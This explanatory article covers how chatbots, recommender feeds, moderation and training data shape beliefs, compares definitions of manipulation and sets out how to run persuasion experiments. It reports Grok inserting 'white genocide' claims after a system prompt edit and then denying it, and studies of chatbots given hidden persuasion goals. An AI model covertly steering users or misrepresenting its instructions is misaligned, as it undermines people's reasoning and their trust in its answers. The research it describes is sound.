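# How AI Systems Can Steer Beliefs: Conversation, Recommendation, Moderation and Training Data

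## The ways an AI system can change what people believe

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can influence what people believe in several ways, only some of which involve an argument. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT answers questions in ordinary language and can argue for a position. A recommender system selects and orders posts, videos or products for each user, so it affects which arguments a person sees without making any itself. Moderation systems remove, hide, demote or label content under a platform's rules. A chatbot's answers also depend on the text it learned from, so it can favour one view before a conversation begins. Persuasion is any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour through communication, and manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing the person's reasoning.

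About half of US adults use AI chatbots, and roughly one in four use them daily, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Political use is less common. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, surveyed 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election and found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had turned to chatbots for political information. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered US voters, in which 15% planned to use chatbots for this purpose. The pollsters recruited through online ads and text messages, so the sample may lean toward people comfortable with digital tools. Shortly before the November midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong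 and recommending candidates.

Ruth, an invented voter, encounters the different kinds of influence in one day. She lives in an American city that will vote on rent control in two weeks, and she has not decided how to vote.

### A question to a chatbot

Ruth asks a chatbot whether rent control would lower rents. The chatbot runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next word is. The system picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The function contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which the developer's training process sets automatically.

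Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes this as involving billions or trillions of examples and weeks or months of computing. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no settled way of answering questions. In post-training, the developer gives it one by training it further on examples of good answers, then having people rate its answers and adjusting the weights to make the kinds they preferred more likely. Ruth will probably get a balanced summary on rent control if the raters reward that, or a confident verdict if they reward that instead.

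Only the developer can change the two stages directly, and Ruth can see very little of either. Some companies do publish the behaviour they are aiming for. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one such document and acknowledges that the company's models do not yet fully match it.

A quicker way to change the answer is through the system prompt, a set of instructions that the chatbot's operator places before Ruth's question and that users normally do not see. The operator may be the developer or another company that builds its own product on the developer's model. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes much of its system prompt text, which is unusual. Its documentation page *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes instructions to be cautious about sharing personal opinions on contested political topics and to give a fair overview of the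 positions instead. Under the same instructions, if Ruth asks Claude to write the best case for rent control, Claude should end with the opposing view. An operator could delete these instructions, or write others that favour one side, without retraining the model.

The model maker's rules partly determine how far an operator may steer a model. OpenAI lets developers and users steer tone, format and even point of view within safety limits, though its models should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only when explicitly instructed to. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise does not cover chatbots that other companies build on OpenAI's models, though OpenAI's usage policies still apply to those companies.

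A single edit to a system prompt can have a large effect. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about a baseball player's salary or how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. xAI blamed an unapproved change to the system prompt and promised to start publishing its prompts, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The edit was easy to notice because it was clumsy. An instruction to mention landlords' costs first whenever a user asks about housing would have been much harder to spot.

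Ruth also could not rely on asking the chatbot. When CNBC asked Grok, it denied having any such programming. Publishing system prompts helps, but Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, points out that Anthropic's published text leaves out the blocks the company adds for memory, web search and other tools. His evidence for those blocks is largely Claude's own description of them, which deserves some of the same caution as Grok's denial.

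Ruth can also change the answer, perhaps without meaning to. Many chatbots remember earlier conversations or accept standing instructions from the user, so a tenant and a landlord may get different replies to the same question. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that records what chatbots say about elections. The researchers told Hsu it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias.

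### A feed of posts

At lunch Ruth opens X, formerly Twitter. She first sees "For You", an algorithmic feed, which means a recommender system chooses and orders its contents. X published code for this system in January 2026.

According to the description that X (2026) released with an update that May, the system first fetches Ruth's recent history: what she liked, replied to and shared, and whom she follows. It gathers candidate posts from the accounts she follows and, through a similarity search, from everyone else. A model then estimates the probability that Ruth will take each of about fifteen actions on each post, among them liking it, replying to it, lingering on it, or blocking its author. The final score is a weighted sum:

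score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Likes and reposts count in a post's favour; blocks, mutes and reports count against it. The highest scores go to the top.

The weights strongly affect which posts rank highest. In an invented example, Ruth has a 10% chance of liking a calm summary of the rent measure, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.1% chance of blocking its author. For an angry post about landlords, the figures are 6%, 5% and 0.2%. With weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −20 for a block, the summary scores 0.18 and the angry post 0.52. An engineer with no opinion about rent control could reverse that order by cutting the weight of a reply to 1, which changes the scores to 0.09 for the summary and 0.07 for the angry post.

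X's staff can therefore change the feed by changing the weights, the training data or the model. Ruth changes it through what she clicks, and people who post can change it by writing posts that provoke replies. Ruth sees the resulting order but not the reasons for it. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from a German media research institute on the January release, noted that the weightings and information about the training data and final model appeared to be missing. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher there, argues that the trained model can now contain a bias that would once have been a readable rule in the code, because emotional and insulting posts draw reactions and the model learns from reactions. His account is plausible, but nobody outside the company can check it directly without the production model. As a remedy, Ruth can switch to the "Following" feed, which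 shows only accounts she has chosen.

### Posts that never appear

Some posts about the rent measure never reach Ruth. Moderation at this scale depends on classifiers, programs that sort content into categories such as spam or graphic violence. X says the uses of its classifiers include detecting spam and enforcing its policies. After ranking posts, it runs a final "visibility" filter that removes deleted posts, spam, violence and gore. Other filters remove posts from accounts Ruth has blocked or posts containing words she has muted.

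The platform writes the rules and decides how certain a classifier must be before the system acts. If a tenants' group pastes the same meeting notice under forty posts, for example, the classifier could wrongly mark it as spam, and Ruth would never learn of the meeting. She would see a label on a post, but she wouldn't notice a removal because it leaves no gap in the feed. Pushing a post far down the ranking has the same effect for her as removing it.

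This makes it hard for users to settle accusations of political bias. According to Leibniz-HBI, many conservatives believed that Twitter restricted their reach under Jack Dorsey. Under Musk, some users say it restricts accounts that disagree with him. A missing post could result from deliberate suppression, an honest error, or a low score.

### The text behind the answers

In the evening Ruth returns to the chatbot and asks about a candidate for the city council. If most of the model's training text describes rent control as a failure, its answers may lean that way even though no one instructed it to. The developer has the most control, since it collects and filters the text, but anyone who publishes online can contribute. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that campaign strategists had begun publishing more material in formats that chatbots favour, such as bullet points. It also quoted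 a warning that the tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find.

Such material can enter an answer through web search or, more slowly, through pretraining. A chatbot with web search may retrieve a page soon after a campaign posts it, and Ruth can often follow a link to the source. The version of Claude described in Anthropic's published prompt has reliable knowledge only up to the end of May 2026, so a page from October could affect its trained-in knowledge only after further training. Once a slant is in the weights, Ruth has no link to follow. She would have to know what the developer included in the training data and what it left out, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes disclosure about training data as limited and inconsistent. Establishing whether slanted text produces slanted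 answers, and how strongly, requires experiments.

### Influence in real time

An influence works in real time when the system adapts to a particular person during the encounter, as it can in conversation. If Ruth says she is worried about her mother's rent, the next reply can address her mother's situation, and if she then objects to a claim, the following reply can answer the objection. The model can adapt in this way without any change to its weights because each message adds to the text it works from.

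A feed can also adapt to a person, using less information. X looks up a user's recent engagement when it assembles a feed, so an angry reply Ruth posts at lunch can affect what she sees when she next refreshes the page. The system can respond to her behaviour without her stating a view.

Speed alone is not enough to meet the definition. A classifier may remove a post within seconds, but it has not adapted to Ruth if it applies the same rule to everyone. The edit to Grok's system prompt also took effect quickly, but it applied across many unrelated conversations. Training data acts earliest, months before Ruth asks anything, and it affects all users of the model. These routes can also combine, as when a chatbot expresses a slant from its training in a reply tailored to the person asking.

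An AI system could influence everyone at once without anyone planning it. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler recorded in October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive said he worried about a case in which the whole world talks to one model and it "just subtly convinces you of something", with no intention behind it. The host, economist Tyler Cowen, replied that after years as a professor he found people pretty hard to persuade.

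### Three questions to ask of a claim

Any claim that an AI system influences beliefs raises three questions. Can the system change people's beliefs when it reaches them? How often does it reach them? Does it influence them by engaging their reasoning or by bypassing it?

Efficacy, the ability to shift beliefs, has had the most attention, partly because Altman predicted in October 2023 that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed people in general intelligence (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). Much of the research since then tests some form of that prediction. In the largest early study, with nearly 77,000 British participants, conversation with an AI system persuaded people significantly more than one-way messages did (University of Oxford, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*).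 The researchers added that effects outside the study might be smaller, because they depend on people's willingness to hold long and effortful conversations about politics.

Persuasive AI has a problem of reach. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that the best models now out-argue expert humans in studies, but says that almost no such persuasion has shown up in elections. He cites a 2026 campaign that sent voters text messages from a chatbot. Only 1.7% responded, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, 170 to 340 out of 100,000 voters would have a long exchange with the chatbot.

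A small effect on many people can shift average opinion more than a large effect on a few. A conversation that moves people by 10 points on a 0–100 scale but reaches one voter in 500 would shift the average across all voters by 0.02 points. A feed that moves people by only a tenth of a point but reaches half of all voters would shift it by 0.05. Tadepalli's argument is also strongest for messages that nobody asked for, whereas Ruth opened the chatbot herself, so it already had her attention. He leaves aside the case of an AI system that controls a platform's recommendations.

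The efficacy and reach of an influence do not show whether it respects a person's judgment. Suppose the chatbot moves Ruth ten points toward supporting rent control. It may have given her accurate evidence that she could check, or cited a study that does not exist. Surveys of her opinion before and after would show the same ten-point change in either case.

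## Deciding whether an influence is persuasion or manipulation

A judge deciding whether the chatbot manipulated Ruth needs a definition of manipulation precise enough to apply. Philosophers have proposed many, and some of the cases they disagree about most come from AI systems.

### Forms of influence that are easy to confuse

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) separates the main forms of influence using the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late. If she argues that shoppers stay out later in summer, so late shifts would earn the team more commission, she is using rational persuasion. The staff can weigh her argument and reject it. If she threatens to fire anyone who goes home, she is using coercion, which removes every acceptable option but one, though the staff still understand what is happening and why they are complying. If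 she makes the same threat but has no authority to fire anyone, she is using deception, which means causing someone to hold a false belief.

Most accounts treat deception as one kind of manipulation, but manipulation can also work with true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tells a traveller about recent plane crashes to keep them off a plane. The crashes happened, but the traveller may badly misjudge the danger after hearing about them.

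A nudge changes how options are arranged without forbidding any of them or significantly changing what they cost. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level is nudging customers, who can still choose cake. Susser and colleagues count a nudge as manipulative only if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people decide, so a nutrition label, which meets neither condition, is not manipulative.

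### Four definitions

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines a system's output as manipulative if it meets three conditions. The output must be likely to shape, reinforce or change people's beliefs, preferences or behavior. It must do this by misrepresenting information or by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics, the mental shortcuts people use to decide quickly. It must also be likely to undermine the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making. Rationally persuasive output instead relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Real conversations often mix the two, as when a fitness coach cites good health research and also shames a client about their body.

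These conditions do not mention intention. Google DeepMind, where most of the team worked, has since built its tests for manipulation on this framework. However, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes manipulation as "deliberately" circumventing a person's capacity to reason. Influence that nobody planned could therefore meet the framework's conditions but would not count as manipulation under this description.

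Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. The target is unaware of it, or cannot easily become aware of it because assumptions that are usually reliable fail. A smoker who sees a graphic warning on a cigarette packet can guess who put it there and why. If the alcohol lobby had secretly paid officials to print the warning, hoping that smokers would take up drinking, the same warning would be manipulative. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly describes AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective that the user cannot see.

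The philosopher Robert Noggle focuses instead on the state of mind the manipulator is trying to produce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), he argued in 1996 that there are standards for beliefs, desires and emotions. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should fit the situation. On this view, manipulation is an attempt to make someone fall short of these standards. This definition doesn't easily account for nagging and peer pressure, which can work without giving anyone a false belief or a misplaced feeling. Noggle's 2025 book covers them by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, which can include giving in against one's better judgment. It is still unclear whether pressure always works that way.

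According to Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation*, manipulators choose a method of getting someone to do, think or feel something without regard to whether the method shows that person any reasons to do so. He first called this influence "careless", but explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that he now prefers "indifference", because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan in detail. A parent may know that a child has excellent reasons to go to bed and still manipulate the child with a bribe that reveals none of them. The definition also covers much ordinary selling, which Klenk accepts because he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition.

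Klenk thinks Susser and colleagues are wrong to define manipulation as hidden influence, and one of his counterexamples is a guilt trip. Janice plans a holiday in New York, but her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels, although nothing was hidden from her. Susser and colleagues would reply that Janice knew what her father was doing and gave in to a bad reason, so the decision remained hers. Klenk also objects that, on their view, a salesman's trick stops being manipulation as soon as the buyer sees through it, so whether it counts as manipulation depends on how alert the buyer is. They respond by reserving "manipulation" for attempts that succeed and using "manipulative practices" for strategies that a reasonable person should expect to succeed. The second term is more useful for judging an AI system because a tester can apply it before the system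 has manipulated anyone.

### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm that an influence can cause. Process harm is damage to a person's reasoning while they are making up their mind. Outcome harm results from the belief or action they end up with, and it can affect them or other people.

Outcome harm and process harm can each occur without the other. A chatbot might give someone sound evidence for a healthier diet, and that person might go on to develop an eating disorder. If a chatbot instead invents a statistic and Ruth votes for the measure that is best for her, she is no worse off, but she did not get to decide based on real evidence. A failed attempt at manipulation also has no bad outcome. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always does process harm, so their tests count manipulative tactics separately from changes in belief. Article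 5 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

Public explanations often merge the harm of a manipulative method with the harm of a bad result. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts a model that gives you facts for a healthcare decision that improves your well-being with one that uses fear to push you into a decision that damages your health. The contrast is clear because the good method also has the good result, so it doesn't help with judging a chatbot that frightens someone into a decision that is good for them.

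Outcome harm also requires a baseline, because a person is worse off only relative to something else. For a social media feed, Carroll and colleagues list baselines including random posts, posts in reverse chronological order, a competitor's feed and no platform at all. Ruth's opinions might look distorted against one baseline and normal against another. Choosing a baseline is partly a value judgment, particularly when the change is political.

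### Four hard cases

The table applies the four definitions to cases that they classify differently. "Noggle" refers to his general account, which defines manipulation as trying to induce a faulty state of mind.

| Case | El-Sayed and colleagues | Susser and colleagues | Noggle | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot says only true things but conceals its goal | Only if its choice of facts misleads | Yes | Only if it aims to mislead | Yes, if it would use any method that worked |
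| A feed promotes angry posts because people click on them | Yes, if the anger impairs judgment | Only if the company means to hide the influence | Only if someone aims at misplaced anger | Yes |
| Training data slants a model and nobody intended it | Possibly, if it misrepresents the evidence | No | No | No |
| A chatbot uses fear to get someone to a doctor | Only if it exaggerates the danger | No, if its purpose and facts are plain | Only if the fear does not fit the danger | Only if it disregards whether the warning reveals a reason to go |

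Suppose a landlords' association runs a housing chatbot, and its system prompt tells the model to win votes against rent control using only true statements. A user, Ruth, assumes it is neutral. Susser and colleagues would call this manipulation because the association deliberately exploits her assumption. For El-Sayed and colleagues, the output is rational persuasion if the facts presented are relevant and fairly chosen, whoever ordered it. But instructing a chatbot to win strongly encourages cherry-picking, which they list among the mechanisms of AI persuasion. In the later DeepMind description, which is stricter, Akbulut and colleagues say that rational persuasion relies on transparent goals. The stricter view seems right for this case, because Ruth would have looked for what the chatbot left out if she had known who ran it.

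A hidden goal may also be good. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask a chatbot for everyday advice. Some chatbots had a harmful hidden goal, such as steering the person toward sponsored products, and others had a beneficial one, such as pointing out cheaper alternatives. Chatbots with harmful goals moved people about 10 points in the intended direction on a 0–100 scale, but those with beneficial goals did not move people significantly in the direction intended. The researchers suggest that people may already have agreed with the beneficial advice. Because both groups of chatbots concealed a goal, the team treats whether an influence is manipulation and whether it is wrong as separate questions.

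**Angry posts in a feed.** The ranking formula from Ruth's lunch break favours an angry post because people react to it. El-Sayed and colleagues wrote their definition for systems that generate text, but its conditions also fit a feed that exploits the pull of anger. Klenk's definition fits too, because the company wants Ruth to keep scrolling and ranks posts without regard to whether they give her a reason to. Klenk's test for app notifications works equally well for the feed. He suggests asking whether the designers would have chosen the same method if it had revealed no reasons to the user.

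Knowing how a feed works may not protect a user from its influence. Klenk imagines a moderate Republican, Marianne, who believes that Twitter's algorithm favours emotional posts and knows that the radicals she follows want to provoke her, but who still becomes more resentful. On Noggle's view, her resentment may well be a faulty emotion. But Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, describes that view as requiring an agent who intentionally influences someone's attitudes, and an engineer who wants clicks may not intend to make anyone angry.

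Carroll and colleagues note that platforms have had to deliberately demote angry posts and clickbait, which suggests that recommender systems had learned to exploit them. They add that how people share and what creators produce may also have helped these posts spread. Whatever the cause, a company that knows about the pattern and leaves it in place can no longer call it an accident.

**An unintended slant.** Suppose the chatbot tells Ruth that rent control has failed everywhere, only because most of its training text makes that claim. Nobody was trying to change her mind, so three of the definitions do not apply. The conditions set by El-Sayed's team could still hold, because the answer misrepresents the evidence and is likely to make her decision worse. But a textbook with an honest mistake could also meet them, and few people would call it manipulative. "Biased" or "wrong" describes the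 chatbot's answer better.

A model can also pick up more than a slant from training. It may imitate the manipulation in novels and internet text, which Carroll and colleagues say is often too subtle to filter out. They also discuss chatbots that sound authoritative when they are wrong, possibly because the tone misled the people who rated answers in post-training. This is closer to manipulation than the slant is because, if that explanation is correct, training reinforced the confident tone for its effect on people.

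A man with chest pain tells a chatbot that he would rather wait until Monday, and it replies that he could die tonight. His fear is proportionate to the danger, and the purpose of the warning is obvious. El-Sayed and colleagues list fearmongering as a manipulative strategy, but they also say that rational thought makes use of relevant emotions. None of the definitions has to count this warning as manipulation. If he instead had a mild rash, and the chatbot hinted at cancer to get him to book a routine appointment, that would count as manipulation even if the appointment did him good.

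According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one common position is that manipulation is always *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. On this view, the man's health might justify the false hint, but only if an honest account of the risk would not have got him to the doctor.

### Whether manipulation needs an intention

The best argument for requiring an intention, made by Susser and colleagues, is that people can reasonably expect their choices to have causes they do not notice, but not intentional meddling. People do not feel controlled when the weather or the order of a menu affects what they choose. On this view, an influence counts as manipulation only if somebody meant to hide it. Carroll and colleagues add that some AI systems try out unfamiliar actions while they learn. If one of those actions happened to be covert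 and harmful, a definition that ignored intention would count it as manipulation even though it happened by chance.

Some cases suggest that manipulation does not require an intent to manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries many versions of an app's design and keeps those that increase purchases or votes for a candidate. It could settle on tactics that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. The tactics would harm the user's reasoning just as much, and if manipulation required intent, a company could escape the charge by automating the search. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that even between people, aiming to get one's way and being reckless about how is enough for manipulation.

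Carroll and colleagues try to keep intention as a criterion for manipulation without assuming that a machine has a mind. They say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They distinguish this from an incentive, which exists whenever a behaviour would increase the system's reward in training, whether or not the system ever acts on it. Researchers could test for intention by changing the situation so that a tactic stops working. If the system switches to another tactic and regains its influence, it looks as if it is planning. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure this, and they would often need access to the model's internal workings.

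*Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* draws a more workable boundary, between accidental and non-accidental influence. A feed trained on clicks promotes angry posts because of their effect on users, so its influence is not accidental even if no engineer wanted it. A slant inherited from training text is accidental, because its effect on users is not why it is there. The distinction doesn't settle who is to blame, which depends on what the developer or operator knew and how much care they took.

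No definition has won general agreement, and some philosophers doubt that one is needed. Anne Barnhill, whom the encyclopedia quotes, suggests identifying the particular feature that prompts the accusation and asking whether that feature is a problem. These questions help to find it:

1. What does the system, or whoever runs it, want the person to believe or do, and does the person know?
2. Are its statements true, and does its selection of them give a fair picture?
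3. Does it rely on a false belief, misdirected attention, pressure, or an emotion that does not fit the situation?
4. Would it have used the same method if the method had revealed no reasons to the person?
5. Did someone choose the method, did training select it for its effect on people, or did it arise by accident?
6. Who knew about the influence and could have changed it?
7. Is anyone worse off, and compared with what?

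## Designing an experiment that measures how persuasive a model is

Suppose Ruth supports rent control more strongly after an evening with a chatbot. The chatbot may have persuaded her, or she may have heard that afternoon that her neighbour's rent had doubled. Researchers can't tell which from her answers before and after. They can estimate how persuasive the chatbot is by comparing many people who talked to it with a control group who did not.

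### The issue, the scale and the starting view

Researchers might want to know whether a chatbot can talk people into supporting rent control. They could write a statement, such as "The city should limit rent increases", and ask people how much they agree, from 0 to 100. They should avoid issues on which nearly everyone already agrees. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) took ten statements from opinion polls for the first part of the large British trial mentioned earlier. They chose statements with moderate support and balanced left-leaning against right-leaning positions.

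The same team later used 697 issues. Using many issues makes the average more general but leaves few people on each one. One of the team's studies had 27,605 people, or about 40 per issue, which is far too few to measure the effect on a single issue such as rent control. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) used only two issues, the US minimum wage and college tuition rates for illegal immigrants. In its first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 raised the share of people on its side by 22 percentage points (pp) on tuition and 16 on the minimum wage. A trial with only one of these issues would have given a different estimate of the model's persuasiveness, however many people took part.

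The response scale also affects what the experiment measures. Shen and colleagues chose a 0–100 slider because it picks up small shifts and because people often crowd at the ends of shorter scales. Chen and colleagues offered five answers and recoded them as support or no support. The result is easy to interpret, but it measures the share of people who support a position rather than how strongly they agree. If researchers split a 0–100 scale at 50, someone who moves from 45 to 55 counts as a convert and someone who moves from 60 to 90 counts as unchanged. A 20-point rise in the share of supporters is therefore not the same as a 20-point rise in average agreement.

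Participants give their view before the conversation. This makes the final estimate more precise, as the arithmetic below shows, but it can reveal what the study is about. Shen's team opened with distractor questions to make this less likely. Researchers can also use the starting view to decide which side the chatbot takes. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, it always argued against the participant's position, which leaves more room for change. However, people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, with or without a chatbot. Researchers therefore have to score the control group the same way so that this drift cancels out.

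### What the control group does

A computer then assigns each participant to a group at random. This makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, such as the share of people who dislike their landlord. If participants chose their own group, those already curious about rent control would probably choose the chatbot.

What the control group does affects what the result means. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders and had the control group chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. The treatment and control groups both spent time typing to a partner, so the difference between them comes from the attempt to persuade. Chen and colleagues showed their control group an unrelated video, which is simpler but doesn't hold the experience of chatting constant.

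Using a static text as the control measures only how much a conversation adds to reading an argument. In the 2025 trial, Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 percentage points more than reading a 200-word message it had written, an increase of 41%. Those figures imply an effect of about 10 points compared with no persuasion, so the same conversation could accurately be reported as having a 3-point or a 10-point effect, depending on the control.

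Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group flip cards that already favoured one side. In their health experiment, people who talked to a model with a hidden goal, but no instruction to use manipulative tactics, were less likely to strengthen their belief than people who read the cards. This shows only that the model did worse than the cards, not that it drove people away from its position.

When an experiment measures persuasion during everyday chatbot use, the natural comparison is between a slanted chatbot and the same chatbot without the slant. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compared two versions that were identical except that one had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever there was an opening.

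### The conversation

Hackenburg's trials let people stop after two exchanges and ended the chat after ten, while Akbulut and colleagues required at least five. A low minimum lets bored participants leave, as they would outside a study, but a high minimum ensures that everyone hears a full argument, which better shows what a model can do with an attentive listener.

The researchers also decide what to tell the model. If they use only one prompt, the results depend as much on the prompt as on the model, so the 2025 trial randomly assigned one of eight persuasion strategies to each conversation. Researchers then have to check that the model tried to persuade, because a model that refuses to argue will look unpersuasive. Chen and colleagues report that their chatbots did not refuse in any conversation.

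### Measuring again

Afterwards, both groups answer the original questions again. In the invented trial, each group has 1,000 people. Average agreement is 58 in the group that talked to the chatbot and 50 in the control group. The standard deviation (SD), which measures how spread out the answers are, is 25.

effect = 58 − 50 = 8 pp

effect in SDs = 8 / 25 = 0.32

standard error = 25 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 1.1

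95% interval = 8 ± 1.96 × standard error ≈ 5.8 to 10.2

The standard error is how much the estimate would typically vary if the researchers repeated the trial with new people. Intervals calculated this way contain the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions. Dividing the effect by the SD helps compare trials that used different scales, but the result depends on how much people disagreed to begin with. The same 8-point shift would be 0.53 SD on an issue where the SD was 15.

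Much of the spread in final answers existed before anyone chatted. If starting and final views have a correlation of 0.8, the researchers can use a regression to remove the part of the spread that starting views predict:

adjusted standard error = standard error × √(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.67

The interval narrows to between 6.7 and 9.3. Without the starting views, the trial would have needed about 2,800 people in each group for the same precision. If some people take part several times, the analysis must allow for that, because counting each conversation as a separate person usually makes the interval too narrow.

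Measuring opinions only at the end of a conversation can miss how they changed along the way. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from the model. About half barely changed their views, while the others shifted early and then moved partway back. The drawback of asking so often is that it keeps reminding participants that someone is measuring their opinion.

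Researchers can also measure what people do. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, participants counted as signing a real petition only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. Across 15 versions of the conversation, the effect on support for the petition barely correlated with the effect on signing it (r = 0.05). In a second study with eight versions, the correlation was 0.18. Both figures are imprecise because there were so few versions. The standard 95% confidence interval around the first runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, so a moderate link is still possible.

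The better reason to measure both attitudes and behaviour is that they changed in different people. The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, and increased signing mainly among those who already did. A trial that measured only attitudes would largely miss the effect on the second group. However, the behaviour measured in these experiments still required little of participants. Signing a petition takes a minute, and in the trial against human persuaders the largest possible donation was £1.

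### Following up and debriefing

Weeks or months later, the researchers ask the same questions again. One month after the 2025 trial, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. The people who return may differ from those who don't, so researchers should measure the immediate and later effects in the same people. In the trial that compared AI with human persuaders, researchers did this when they contacted participants again after five to ten months.

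A debrief tells participants what the study was for and corrects anything false they may have heard. Akbulut and colleagues had invented the charities, investment funds and food supplements in their tasks, so they debriefed participants with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. An immediate debrief may undo some of the persuasion before the follow-up, but a delayed one leaves people with false beliefs for weeks. Participants in the 2025 trial were debriefed in the first session, so its one-month figure measures the persuasion that remained after they knew about the experiment.

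### When most people never have the conversation

Nearly all paid participants have the conversation they are assigned, but most voters who are sent a link to a chatbot ignore it, so researchers need two different estimates of the effect.

In a hypothetical experiment, a campaign texts a chatbot link to 10,000 voters chosen at random from a list of 20,000. Of those who get the text, 12% use the chatbot, as do 2% of the others, who find it on their own. A month later, average support for rent control is 50.6 among people who got the text and 50.0 among those who did not.

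The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone assigned to a treatment, including those it never reached:

intention-to-treat effect = 50.6 − 50.0 = 0.6 pp

The complier effect is the estimated effect on people who used the chatbot because they got the text:

complier effect = intention-to-treat effect / difference in the share reached = 0.6 / (0.12 − 0.02) = 6 pp

The campaign mostly cares about the 0.6, which is the effect of sending its texts. Someone who wants to know how strongly the conversation affects the people who have it needs the 6. Comparing users with non-users would measure neither effect, because people who open a link about rent control probably differ from those who delete it.

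The division gives the right answer only under certain assumptions:

1. The campaign assigned the texts at random, and one voter's text does not affect another voter. Forwarding the link would break this.
2. The text makes a real difference to how many people use the chatbot.
3. The text changes opinions only by getting people to use the chatbot. If it also said that rents had risen 30%, it could sway people who never clicked, and the formula would credit the chatbot with their change.
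4. Nobody does the reverse of what the assignment encourages, for example by using the chatbot only if they did not get the text.

Dividing by a small number also magnifies the uncertainty. With an SD of 25 and the same adjustment for starting views, the interval around 0.6 runs from about 0.2 to 1.0, so the complier effect could be anywhere from 2 to 10 pp. This effect applies only to the 10% of voters who used the chatbot because of the text. The 88% who ignored the text might have reacted quite differently to the chatbot.

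### How a trial can mislead

**Participants may try to please the researchers.** After hearing ten minutes of argument for rent control, they can easily guess which answer is wanted. Giving the control group a neutral chat doesn't solve this, because that group has nothing to guess. Researchers can test for the problem by telling a random subset of participants which result they expect and checking whether those participants' answers shift toward it. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as politeness. That is convincing for the effect that remained, but the AI's effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points over those months, and politeness could still explain some of the drop.

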